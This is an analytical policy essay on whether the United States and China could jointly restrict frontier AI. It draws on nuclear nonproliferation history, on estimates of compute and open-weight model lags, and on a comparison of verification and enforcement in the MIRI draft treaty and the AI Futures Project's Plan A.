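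The superpowers sometimes had more trouble with their allies than with each other. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States organised the main exporters of nuclear technology into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Soviet Union supported the idea early, while France held out. Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, complained that the Western Europeans had been the "most troublesome". Washington also pressed West Germany over a contract to sell Brazil nuclear plants and fuel-making equipment. West Germany refused to cancel the deal, but it slowed and was never fully carried out. A US–China agreement to limit frontier AI would probably meet similar resistance from allies that sell chips or want frontier systems of their own.

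### Parity, Germany and other objections

Four scholars discussed Coe and Vaynman's theory in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a roundtable for historians and political scientists. Three mostly welcomed it. The fourth, the Italian historian Leopoldo Nuti, accepted that the superpowers had colluded but disagreed with the theory about why.

Nuti thinks the main cause was strategic parity: the Soviet Union had gradually become able to do as much damage to the United States as it would suffer in return. While American territory was safe, Washington could strengthen NATO by stationing nuclear weapons in Europe and giving its allies some control over them. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, an ally with that control could draw the United States into a catastrophic war. The crises over Berlin and Cuba made that danger obvious to both governments.

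Nuti argues that Moscow worried most about West Germany. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said that "the treaty is directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. Soviet officials resented India's criticism of the treaty in 1967 and 1968 because it might encourage West Germany to refuse to sign it too. Moscow did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974. By then West Germany had signed the treaty, and a nuclear India could help balance China.

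This episode is evidence against a theory in which the superpowers care about the spread of nuclear weapons in general, although Soviet support for the Nuclear Suppliers Group soon afterwards is evidence for it. The timing of the treaty doesn't settle the question either, because France's first test in 1960, China's in 1964 and the approach of parity all came within a few years of each other.

Nuti also found errors in the evidence. Coe and Vaynman list Italy as an early supporter of the treaty that needed no American pressure, but Italy fought it hard and ratified only in 1975. They claim that neither superpower interfered with the nuclear status of countries in the other's bloc, but the United States offered Romania nuclear technology to encourage its independence from Moscow. Their model assumes that only a superpower can stop a determined state, but Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981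 and Syria in 2007. The forum includes no reply from Coe and Vaynman. Miscoding Italy doesn't overturn the pattern, but the Romanian case matters more because it shows one superpower using nuclear technology to win over the other's ally while the two were supposedly colluding.

If Nuti is right, two rivals agree to exclude others only after each feels exposed to the other. Washington doesn't seem to have reached that point with AI, judging by Bessent's remark that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence. Even if the two countries reached parity, an AI agreement might not be stable. Under nuclear parity, neither superpower could escape retaliation by building somewhat more missiles, whereas in Gan's model a country that cheats from an equal position gets ahead at once.

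Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, asked whether a rising China would collude with the United States as the Soviet Union had. So far the signs are poor. According to the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, Russia and China now undermine sanctions against the spread of nuclear weapons that they once supported. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference ended without agreement, and BASIC, a research group in London, says the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme was a major reason. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that willing states will lose confidence if the great powers stop acting together, but the treaty has not yet lost enough members to test that.

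### When enforcers hide violations

Somebody normally has to expose a violation before it can be punished. The United States, the treaty's strongest supporter, often had better intelligence about secret nuclear programmes than other governments did. Declassified documents show that it sometimes kept this intelligence to itself.

| Could Washington stop the programme? | Would others follow? | Programmes | What Washington did |
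|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Serious danger | Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 | Hid what it knew |
| Unlikely | Little danger | Argentina, Brazil | Told others |
| Likely | Varied | South Korea, Taiwan, North Korea, Libya, Algeria, Iraq after 1990 | Told others |

The last column describes the general pattern, and "told others" includes private messages to other governments as well as public statements. The first column reflects what American officials believed at the time, so North Korea is listed among the programmes that Washington expected to stop.

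Israel is the clearest case. By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding that Israel would neither test a weapon nor announce that it had one. In return, Nixon probably promised not to press Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kissinger wrote that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself", because Arab states might seek their own bombs or Soviet protection. Officials also feared that much more distant countries would think the treaty weak and decline to sign it.

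The second fear fits Kaplow's (2014) theory that states use an agreement's record of violations to judge how well it will work in future. Disclosing a violation that nobody can reverse worsens that record without any benefit. But if governments know that an enforcer hides such violations, they learn less from its silence. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 10% chance that an American ally is secretly building a frontier AI system, and that Washington would know if it were. Washington's silence would reduce that chance to zero if Beijing expected it to report every such programme, but only to about 5% if Beijing expected it to hide half of them.

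Selective enforcement also favors the most committed violators. Kaplow (2015) finds that a state's pattern of membership in nuclear agreements affects how likely others are to take costly measures against it, and argues that enforcers use membership to judge whether such measures would work. Enforcers might then sanction a hesitant government but quietly accommodate one that has gone too far to turn back. Anyone planning to cheat would learn to move fast and hide the project until it was irreversible.

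In a two-member agreement, each side punishes the other's violations, so neither needs a third state to report them. But the victim may still prefer to stay silent, because exposing a violation could anger its own public, encourage outsiders or force it into a race it doesn't want. In the earlier example with false alarms in 5% of years, monitors had to catch at least 21% of cheating to deter it. If they caught 30% but the victim ignored four in ten of the violations they found, only 18% of cheating would be punished, which is too little to deter it. Confidential penalties avoid this problem, as long as each member expects one every time it is caught. For example, the victim can keep a violation secret and still demand that its partner shut down a training run.

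### Exclusion without restraint

The superpowers limited the spread of nuclear weapons to other states while they went on arming themselves. The Soviet Union had about four times as many warheads in the mid-1980s as when it signed the NPT, and the United States replaced many of its older weapons with more accurate ones. The treaty committed its nuclear members to pursue disarmament, but Gavin, in his introduction to the 2015 forum, doubts that either superpower took this very seriously. The case is therefore decent evidence that two rivals can jointly exclude others, but almost no evidence about whether they can jointly restrain themselves.

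The arms race even helped keep other countries out of the nuclear club. West Germany and Japan could do without nuclear weapons partly because the American arsenal protected them, and as Gavin points out, that protection required more nuclear forces. Members of an AI restraint club could offer allies access to their existing systems but could not promise to stay ahead of every threat. Because they would be obeying a limit themselves, though, they could better answer the charge of hypocrisy that the nuclear powers have faced since the Non-Proliferation Treaty's first review conference in 1975. That might persuade more outsiders to comply without coercion.

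The nuclear arrangement could also survive some proliferation. When India tested its device in 1974, each superpower had thousands of warheads, so India did not threaten either one's position. Pakistan and North Korea followed, and the United States remained far stronger than either. An agreement to limit frontier AI would have much less room for error, because its members would have stopped at a fixed level of capability, and the first outsider to reach that level would be their equal.

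### Whether great powers give up weapons that have no substitute

There is less precedent for major powers jointly restraining themselves than for their keeping a technology from others. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear case in which major powers held back a powerful military technology without having something ready to replace it. They consider a nonproliferation agreement, combined with rules on how states may use the technology, the only international arrangement for such technologies with a strong precedent. By this account, a US–China agreement to keep frontier AI from other states would follow an established pattern, but an agreement that also stopped the US and China from developing it would be new.

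The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is probably the best counterexample. It limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could have against each other's missiles. At first, each country could have two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, but from 1974 it could have only one site. The treaty also banned the development and testing of defences based at sea, in the air or in space, so it restricted research as well as deployment. It lasted 30 years, six times as long as the average cartel.

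In theory, the worst danger to a restraint club is that one member gains a decisive lead. A reliable missile shield would give a country that lead, because it could attack without fear of retaliation. The treaty addressed this danger by requiring both superpowers to give up most of their missile defences, so each could still punish the other. The historian James Cameron notes that the 1972 agreements fitted the economist Thomas Schelling's view that arms control should aim at strategic stability.

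The treaty also survived a serious violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, farther from the Soviet border than the treaty allowed. The United States protested for years but stayed in the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down. The United States could wait that long because a single radar could not protect the Soviet Union from thousands of warheads. If one member of an AI agreement secretly trained a system, the other might not have as much time to respond.

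Even so, the ABM Treaty fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim better than it first appears. The defences of 1972 would probably have failed against a large attack, so neither side gave up a reliable weapon. Both also had a substitute, since they could deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. The United States withdrew in 2002, when it wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea and no longer regarded Russia as its main threat.

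Substitutes also weakened the other agreement of 1972, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Both sides then got around the freeze by fitting more warheads to each missile. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a whole class of weapons, but only those launched from land, so both countries could still launch such missiles from ships and aircraft.

The claim is hard to refute, because almost every weapon has a partial substitute, and a critic can always call that substitute adequate. Few technologies have been this important, so the lack of a precedent is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The restraint club depends on whether the two governments would have an adequate substitute for more advanced AI. They could keep using every system below the limit, which would preserve many of the commercial benefits, and their nuclear forces would still deter an attack.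 That substitute would no longer be adequate if either government came to believe that a stronger AI system could find the other's missile submarines or disable its command networks. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a RAND workshop that suggested even near-term AI could undermine nuclear stability between the United States and China.

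## Who could reach the frontier, and how soon

The United States and China can keep other countries from building frontier AI only if few of them are close to doing so. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the two countries employed 70% of the world's top machine learning researchers and had 90% of its computing power. They also attracted more than twice as much AI investment as all other countries combined. By these measures frontier AI is a duopoly, though the two countries' shares are very unequal.

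### The two leaders

About 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, according to IFP, an American think tank. If the United States and China have 90% between them, China has about 15%. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one, and the writer Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Dividing the same 90% by those ratios would give China 9% or 11% of the world's compute. Outsiders have the remaining 10%, so China has roughly as much compute as all of them combined. It still counts as the second leader because one government controls its resources, while the outsiders' compute is spread across many countries and partly serves American companies.

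Outsiders look stronger when data centres of all kinds are counted. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts American capacity at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and Chinese capacity at just over 24. The rest of Asia and the Pacific has about 15, Europe, the Middle East and Africa about 14, and Latin America about 2. Much of this capacity runs ordinary business software and websites, but it shows that outsiders can already build and power large computing sites. Their main shortage is of AI chips.

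China is short of chips too. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest AI data centres. They estimated its power use from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used that to estimate its computing capacity. They put the capacity at about 81,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick), with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

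Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Somala and Bye estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Export controls have kept its manufacturer, SMIC, on an older production process. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that Huawei's output will fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions about how many chips it can make. Chinese companies also have less to spend. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

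A ninefold advantage in compute speeds up research by less than nine times. Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, which gives nearly the same figure. By that rule, an outsider with a tenth of a leading laboratory's compute would do research about a third as fast, not counting any gains from copying.

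### How far behind China is

Most measurements of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so the comparison is a reasonable guide to China's position, though a Chinese developer could have a stronger model that it hasn't released.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched its score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up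 from about three in October 2025.

The lag is longer on some tasks. In October 2026 Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the test questions are public but eight to ten where they are private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

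A single model can look level with the frontier or months behind it, depending on the index. Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points when it appeared in October, two more than Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher. Raschka used another of the company's indexes, one that keeps a common scale over time, and found Kimi 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November.

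It is just as uncertain whether the gap is narrowing or widening. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates, from the length of the tasks models can complete, that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. That length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months if both rates continued. But Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

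All these figures may understate the American lead, because they leave out models that American companies haven't released. They also measure the lead in months, and models now improve more in a month than they used to. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If the same holds for other leading developers, a three-month lag is now about as large a gap in capability as a six-month lag was then.

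Raschka's figures allow a rough check. The best closed score rose 14 points in the twelve weeks from June to the start of September, from about 323 to about 337, and then 31 points in the next thirteen weeks, reaching 368 by December. Scores jump when new models are released, so the exact ratio means little, but a follower still improving at the earlier rate would need about six months to match the last three months of progress.

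### The strongest outsiders

No developer outside the US and China has a model close to the leaders' models. Winter-Levy and Leicht found no sign that the gap was narrowing for Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada, the companies their governments hope will reduce dependence on foreign AI. Winter-Levy and Leicht suggest that such countries can stay about a year behind the frontier through efficient imitation, if it continues to work.

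France is probably the closest. Mistral trains its own large models, and in 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, became Mistral's largest shareholder. That year the European Commission proposed building computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If the chips were as powerful as Nvidia's B200, each centre would have three times Horinger's capacity. Winter-Levy and Leicht judge that France's energy, compute and talent still fall short of its ambitions.

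South Korea may be better placed than France in hardware. It makes advanced memory chips. In 2025 its government chose five domestic teams to compete to build a national model, and later that year Nvidia announced that it would supply the country with more than 260,000 chips. Those chips could have more than half the capacity of Colossus 2, but they are going to several companies and the government, so using them for a single large training run would require an unusual amount of cooperation.

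The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and energy but fewer researchers. In 2025 the Emirates announced a data centre campus of up to 5 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia founded a state AI company, Humain. Both countries rely on American chips, which they need American export licences to buy, so Washington has more control over them than over France or South Korea.

Britain has many excellent researchers, but its leading laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Japan has strong industry and capital, though its biggest AI investor, SoftBank, has put much of its money into OpenAI. India and Canada are further back. India's Sarvam released a 105-billion-parameter model in March 2026, and Canada's Cohere released a small one called Tiny Aya, according to Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Weeks earlier, Arcee AI, a little-known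 American start-up, had begun releasing a model almost four times the size of Sarvam's. Public bodies can train models too. According to Mozilla, a Swiss consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and published everything, including the data.

This ranking is a judgement and could change quickly if several outsiders worked together. Between them, France, South Korea and one of the Gulf states would have researchers, memory chips, energy and money, and a US–China agreement would give them a reason to combine these. Winter-Levy and Leicht list three strategies for such countries: allying closely with one of the two powers, playing them off against each other, or building frontier AI of their own. If Washington and Beijing agreed on whom to exclude, playing them off would no longer work, and allying with one of them would offer only AI below the limit.

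### Shortcuts for a follower

Downloading a model is the easiest way to catch up. If the United States and China had frozen their development on 3 December 2026, anyone could already have downloaded a model about three months behind the best released system, and no government could have recalled it. An outsider that trailed by a year and advanced at a third of the leaders' speed before the freeze would need three years to catch up on its own, but only nine months if it started from that model.

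That assumes the outsider can improve a model it did not train. A download includes the finished parameters but usually not the means of producing them. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases, and none included a full account of the training data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also predicts that closed developers will pull ahead in at least one area, possibly because they can train directly on their users' feedback. A newcomer would have few users to learn from.

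Preventing further open-weight releases would take a domestic ban in both countries. According to Mozilla, Washington considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Beijing would have more to lose from one, because open-weight models help Chinese companies win users abroad, often on American hardware. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips helps Chinese models spread. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission adds in *Two Loops* (2026) that open models lower the compute needed to put AI to use, so China may gain an advantage in manufacturing despite limits on training.

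Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, requires only access to the stronger model. Kimi K3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol both cost $10 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), according to Willison. A follower that wanted a million worked answers of 10,000 tokens each would pay $100,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model. The answers can teach the follower's model to imitate the stronger one but do little to help it surpass that model.

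Parrack warns that distillation or the theft of a model's parameters could erase much or all of the American lead overnight, and believes that leading laboratories are not on track to keep out a hostile government's spies. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest because it sells closed models, wants Washington to disrupt distillation and tighten chip controls to stop Chinese developers from staying near the frontier. A US–China agreement would make both governments want to prevent others from catching up this way. But they would have to restrict sales of their countries' best models, so they could no longer use cheap access to discourage competitors.

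Skilled researchers know methods that nobody has published, and about 30% of top researchers already work outside the two countries. Wang notes that American laboratories attract Chinese researchers with higher salaries, more compute and talented colleagues. A freeze would make that compute less attractive to anyone who wanted to train the next frontier model, and outsiders could offer them work that had become illegal in both member countries. The members could forbid their researchers to take such jobs, but the ban would be hard to enforce against anyone who had already left.

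### What a fixed frontier would cost to reach

The price of using AI at a given level of ability has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which calculated the cheapest way to reach certain scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the same trend as a fall of 47% every three months since 2023. But both figures measure the price of getting answers from an existing model. A developer can make answers much cheaper by compressing a large model into a small one, while an outsider without a model must first pay to train one or obtain a copy.

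The cost of training has fallen more slowly. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Their data ended in 2023, before AI did much of the research, so the current rate may be faster. Roodman and Bye's comparison of AI with other technologies implies that a dollar also buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year as the year before.

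Suppose a frontier training run costs $1 billion when the members stop. The table shows what a run of the same quality would cost later if both trends continued.

| Time since the freeze | Compute needed halves every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $360 million | $230 million | $120 million |
| 2 years | $130 million | $53 million | $15 million |
| 3 years | $47 million | $12 million | $2 million |

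In the middle column, a project that only a very large company could afford becomes affordable for a university within three years. If the members kept newer and cheaper chips away from outsiders, only better methods would lower the cost, to about $350 million after one year, $125 million after two and $44 million after three.

The same calculation works for chips. If the frontier run would occupy all of Colossus 2 for three months, it would take a data centre the size of Horinger three and a half years today. With the compute requirement halving every eight months, the run would take Horinger just over five months if it started two years after the freeze. An outsider could match Horinger's capacity with about 32,000 B200 chips, far fewer than South Korea expects to receive.

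These figures probably understate the cost of catching up. They cover one successful training run but not the experiments and failures before it, the staff or the data. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that most measured efficiency gains appear only in very large models, so they would help an outsider with a small budget much less. A freeze would also leave outsiders fewer new methods to copy. But the members would probably keep working to make their permitted models cheaper to train and run, and any methods they published or leaked would help outsiders too.

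Rising compute requirements make the frontier more expensive to reach each year during a race, but it gets cheaper to reach under a freeze. Winter-Levy and Leicht observe that each new generation of frontier systems has taken more computing power to run. Better models attract users, whose payments fund more compute and still better models. Interconnects describes open-weight models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because closed ones keep taking on more valuable tasks.

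A rising limit could prevent this. Suppose that in a normal year better methods are worth 1.5 doublings of compute, and leading developers also double their compute twice. If the members let the limit rise by 1.5 doublings a year, reaching it would always take the same amount of compute. They would advance at 43% of their usual pace (1.5 doublings a year instead of 3.5). A slower pace would be safer in the short run but easier for outsiders to match.

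### What the members need from outsiders

The two members would have to control the supply of advanced chips to stop outsiders from buying enough compute to reach the frontier, and much of that supply lies outside both countries. Every advanced chip factory relies on machines and expertise from the Dutch company ASML, and Winter-Levy and Leicht note that the United States cannot quickly replicate ASML's most advanced equipment. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's leading chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to those chips. If South Korea refused to cooperate with a policy that excluded it from frontier AI, the members would have trouble equipping their own data centres.

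None of these suppliers could easily build frontier AI alone. ASML needs American components, TSMC needs ASML's machines, and both TSMC and the memory makers need designs and customers that are mostly American. This gives Washington leverage in return, which worked when the Dutch government agreed not to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. But the Netherlands was then helping an ally against a rival. Under a US–China agreement, Washington would be asking it to help exclude other Europeans, possibly including the French developer in which ASML owns a large share. Taiwan presents a different problem, because Beijing regards it as part of China and would be very unlikely to sign an agreement that treated its government as a partner.

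A shortage of AI chips currently helps keep outsiders from reaching the frontier. IFP reports that orders for the main inputs to AI chips far exceed supply in 2026, and that some customers are offering twice the usual price. Most of the chips go to the United States. If a freeze led American companies to buy fewer, manufacturers would have spare capacity and a strong incentive to sell it to outsiders. American demand might not fall if companies used the chips to serve customers instead of training new models, so the effect depends on whether the members limit compute for training, for serving customers, or for both.

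Outsiders could also use the chips they already own, which an embargo on new chips would not affect. Developers have kept using each generation of chips to train frontier models for roughly four years, according to IFP, and 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters relied mainly on Nvidia's previous generation in December 2025. Under a freeze, old chips would become more useful over time, because better methods would let developers reach the limit with them.

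The record of export controls suggests some new chips would get through anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought China chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s through 2025, about a third of its total compute. The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, but even the low end is more than three times Horinger's capacity. Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that trade data suggest $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia. If China joined in enforcing the controls, smugglers would lose their biggest customer, but both governments would have to watch many more destinations.

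Chinese cooperation would also remove an alternative supplier. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped chip exports to most of the world, a policy the Trump administration has since dropped. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the caps would push countries such as India, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates towards Chinese technology and open-source AI. If China joined the agreement, these countries could no longer turn to it, though Huawei makes too few chips to supply many of them anyway.

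The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could therefore demand a lot in return for their consent. They might want access to the members' best models, or a promise to keep buying equipment and chips at today's rate. That promise would be dangerous, because growing compute shortens the response window.

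## What two written proposals do about cheating and outsiders

Two detailed proposals for a US–China agreement would try to win over these countries by letting them join. The first, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American research group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods.

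The second proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a year-by-year story. In it, the two governments make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and go on to superintelligence in 2040. The project recommends this course but doesn't predict it. It puts the chance of something like it at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo.

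Both proposals allow for members other than the United States and China. The MIRI treaty is open to every state, though those two would run it. Plan A begins as a deal between the two but grows to include most major countries.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | No training above 10²⁴ operations, and a ban on much AI research | A shared ceiling on capability that rises in steps, then a pause |
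| Checks | Declared chips, resident inspectors, each side's own intelligence | Declared chips, audited data centres, published research |
| Answer to a breach | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Destruction of data centres built since the deal |
| Non-members | No advanced chips, and pressure to join | Invited in and allowed to catch up |

### What they would limit

The MIRI draft sets its limit below what developers had already reached. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models but could not use more than 10²³ operations to train any of them further. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the draft aims to limit how much anyone could improve it.

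Scher and colleagues expect better methods to weaken this cap, since the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. The draft leaves groups of chips unmonitored up to the equivalent of 16 H100s, and a group that size would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If methods kept improving at that rate for just over four years, the same group could then train, in two years, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

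The draft therefore bans research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training across many sites. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. They concede that a different approach to AI might need just a few people and ordinary computers, which would be much harder to detect.

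Plan A lets AI keep advancing but forbids a runaway process in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Both governments raise the ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate until the pause, which can continue past 2040 if researchers still can't make more powerful systems safe. A rising ceiling tempts outsiders less than a frozen one would, and it gives an honest member a chance to catch up with one that cheats.

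But most of the permitted progress comes from adding compute, which makes a breakdown more dangerous. Kokotajlo says that a country one year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033. The same problem arises in Gan's model, where, on its main assumptions, an agreement fails after about 19 months, long before a five-year pause would end. The MIRI draft would allow a cap on annual AI chip production to prevent this build-up of compute.

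### How much could stay hidden

Under the MIRI draft, every group of chips larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must move to a declared site within 120 days. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve any training run above 10²² operations. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find data centres with 10,000 chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Each country would depend heavily on the other's police and sales records to find the smallest groups.

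The United States and China would also gather their own intelligence. The treaty's technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned, and neither could interfere with the other's satellites. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Plan A accepts that some compute will stay hidden. Kokotajlo put the share of useful compute outside large data centres at "effectively like 1%". Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could divert "between 0.1% and 1.4%" of the world's AI compute "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation" if it began a competent effort a year before the deal.

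The scenario assumes that the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so these small shares would amount to a hidden stock of between 200,000 and 2.8 million. Even the low figure is more than twice Horinger's estimated capacity.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. The AI Futures Project cares more about their share of all chips, because a secret project has to outpace the open ones. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a secret project with 1% as much compute as the open ones would need ten years to make the progress they could make in one. This roughly agrees with the AI Futures Project's own estimate, which Alexander gives as more than a decade before hidden chips could produce a decisive advantage.

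That comparison is less reassuring during a pause. The secret project could use every published method to reach the ceiling, then make half a year's worth of full-speed progress beyond it over the next five years. If one year of such progress could lead to superintelligence, as Kokotajlo suggests for 2029, a half-year lead is worrying.

China may also have chips that its own government can't find. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into the country in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Kokotajlo points out that if Beijing doesn't know where these chips are, it can't prove that it isn't using them. China could then appear to be cheating from the first day of an agreement even if it was complying.

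As its other check, Plan A requires developers to publish their training methods and what they do in their research data centres, but not their trained models or their customers' conversations. Like the American carmakers' patent pool, this makes a breakthrough less valuable to the company that finds it. But according to a comment in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan, one of the plan's authors has conceded that slowing research would depend mainly on regulators.

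Another commenter doubts that regulators could identify dangerous techniques in time. In his example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper on a technique that seems harmless, and companies elsewhere copy the technique before an overstretched American agency can work out whether it is dangerous.

### What happens after a violation

Under the MIRI draft, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection." The host must open the site within 24 hours, and inspectors can make up to 20 such visits to each country a year. But the executive council must approve every inspection by consensus, and its only members at first are the United States and China, so either can block an inspection on its own territory.

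Either the United States or China could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement, since that needs consensus too. This makes the procedures much weaker against these two countries, whose cheating matters most, than against third countries. Refusing an inspection would arouse suspicion, but as Iraq showed, a government may obstruct inspectors for reasons unrelated to the weapons being sought.

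Each founder would then have to rely on what it can do alone. The draft lets any member with credible evidence act without first getting the council's permission. That member may sabotage another state's AI development, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its data centres, and the other members promise not to retaliate. Both the threat of such action and the promise not to retaliate are hard to believe between two nuclear powers.

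A member can leave the treaty after giving 12 months' notice, but must hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips during that time. Nobody could easily force the United States or China to do so. The treaty has no end date, which avoids the unravelling that a fixed term can cause.

Plan A proposes ways to punish cheating without attacking either country's home territory. New chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival government. Each country could also build its new data centres near the other, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each could disable or seize the other's data centres, and both would return to roughly the compute they had in 2029. Scher and colleagues mention similar measures but leave them out of their draft.

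This would make cheating less likely to produce a decisive lead, provided both sides lost their new compute at about the same time. The blogger Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that such exposed data centres invite a first strike or a hasty reaction to a false alarm. Nuclear forces deter an attack because enough of them would survive to strike back, but these data centres would not survive. Kokotajlo expects each government to hold back because it would lose its own data centres in return. That would be true only if neither government could disable the other's data centres first and still protect its own.

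Friedman also complains that the plan treats the host countries as merely convenient locations. Kokotajlo replies that if Canada refuses, the two governments can choose another country, and that many would welcome the influence. But the host would control something both governments value, and might disagree with them about when to give it up.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a more basic objection, that the plan has no procedures for making decisions and so contains "only half of a deal". If an audit finds unexplained computing, someone has to decide whether it is an accounting error or a secret project. The MIRI draft at least names who decides, although each founder can veto the decision.

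### Admitting outsiders or coercing them

Scher and colleagues expect a US–China agreement without global enforcement to last only a couple of years before the next developer catches up. Under their draft, members could buy advanced chips freely as long as inspectors tracked them, while non-members would usually get none. States that still refused to join and worked towards superintelligence would face sanctions and visa bans, and eventually sabotage or force.

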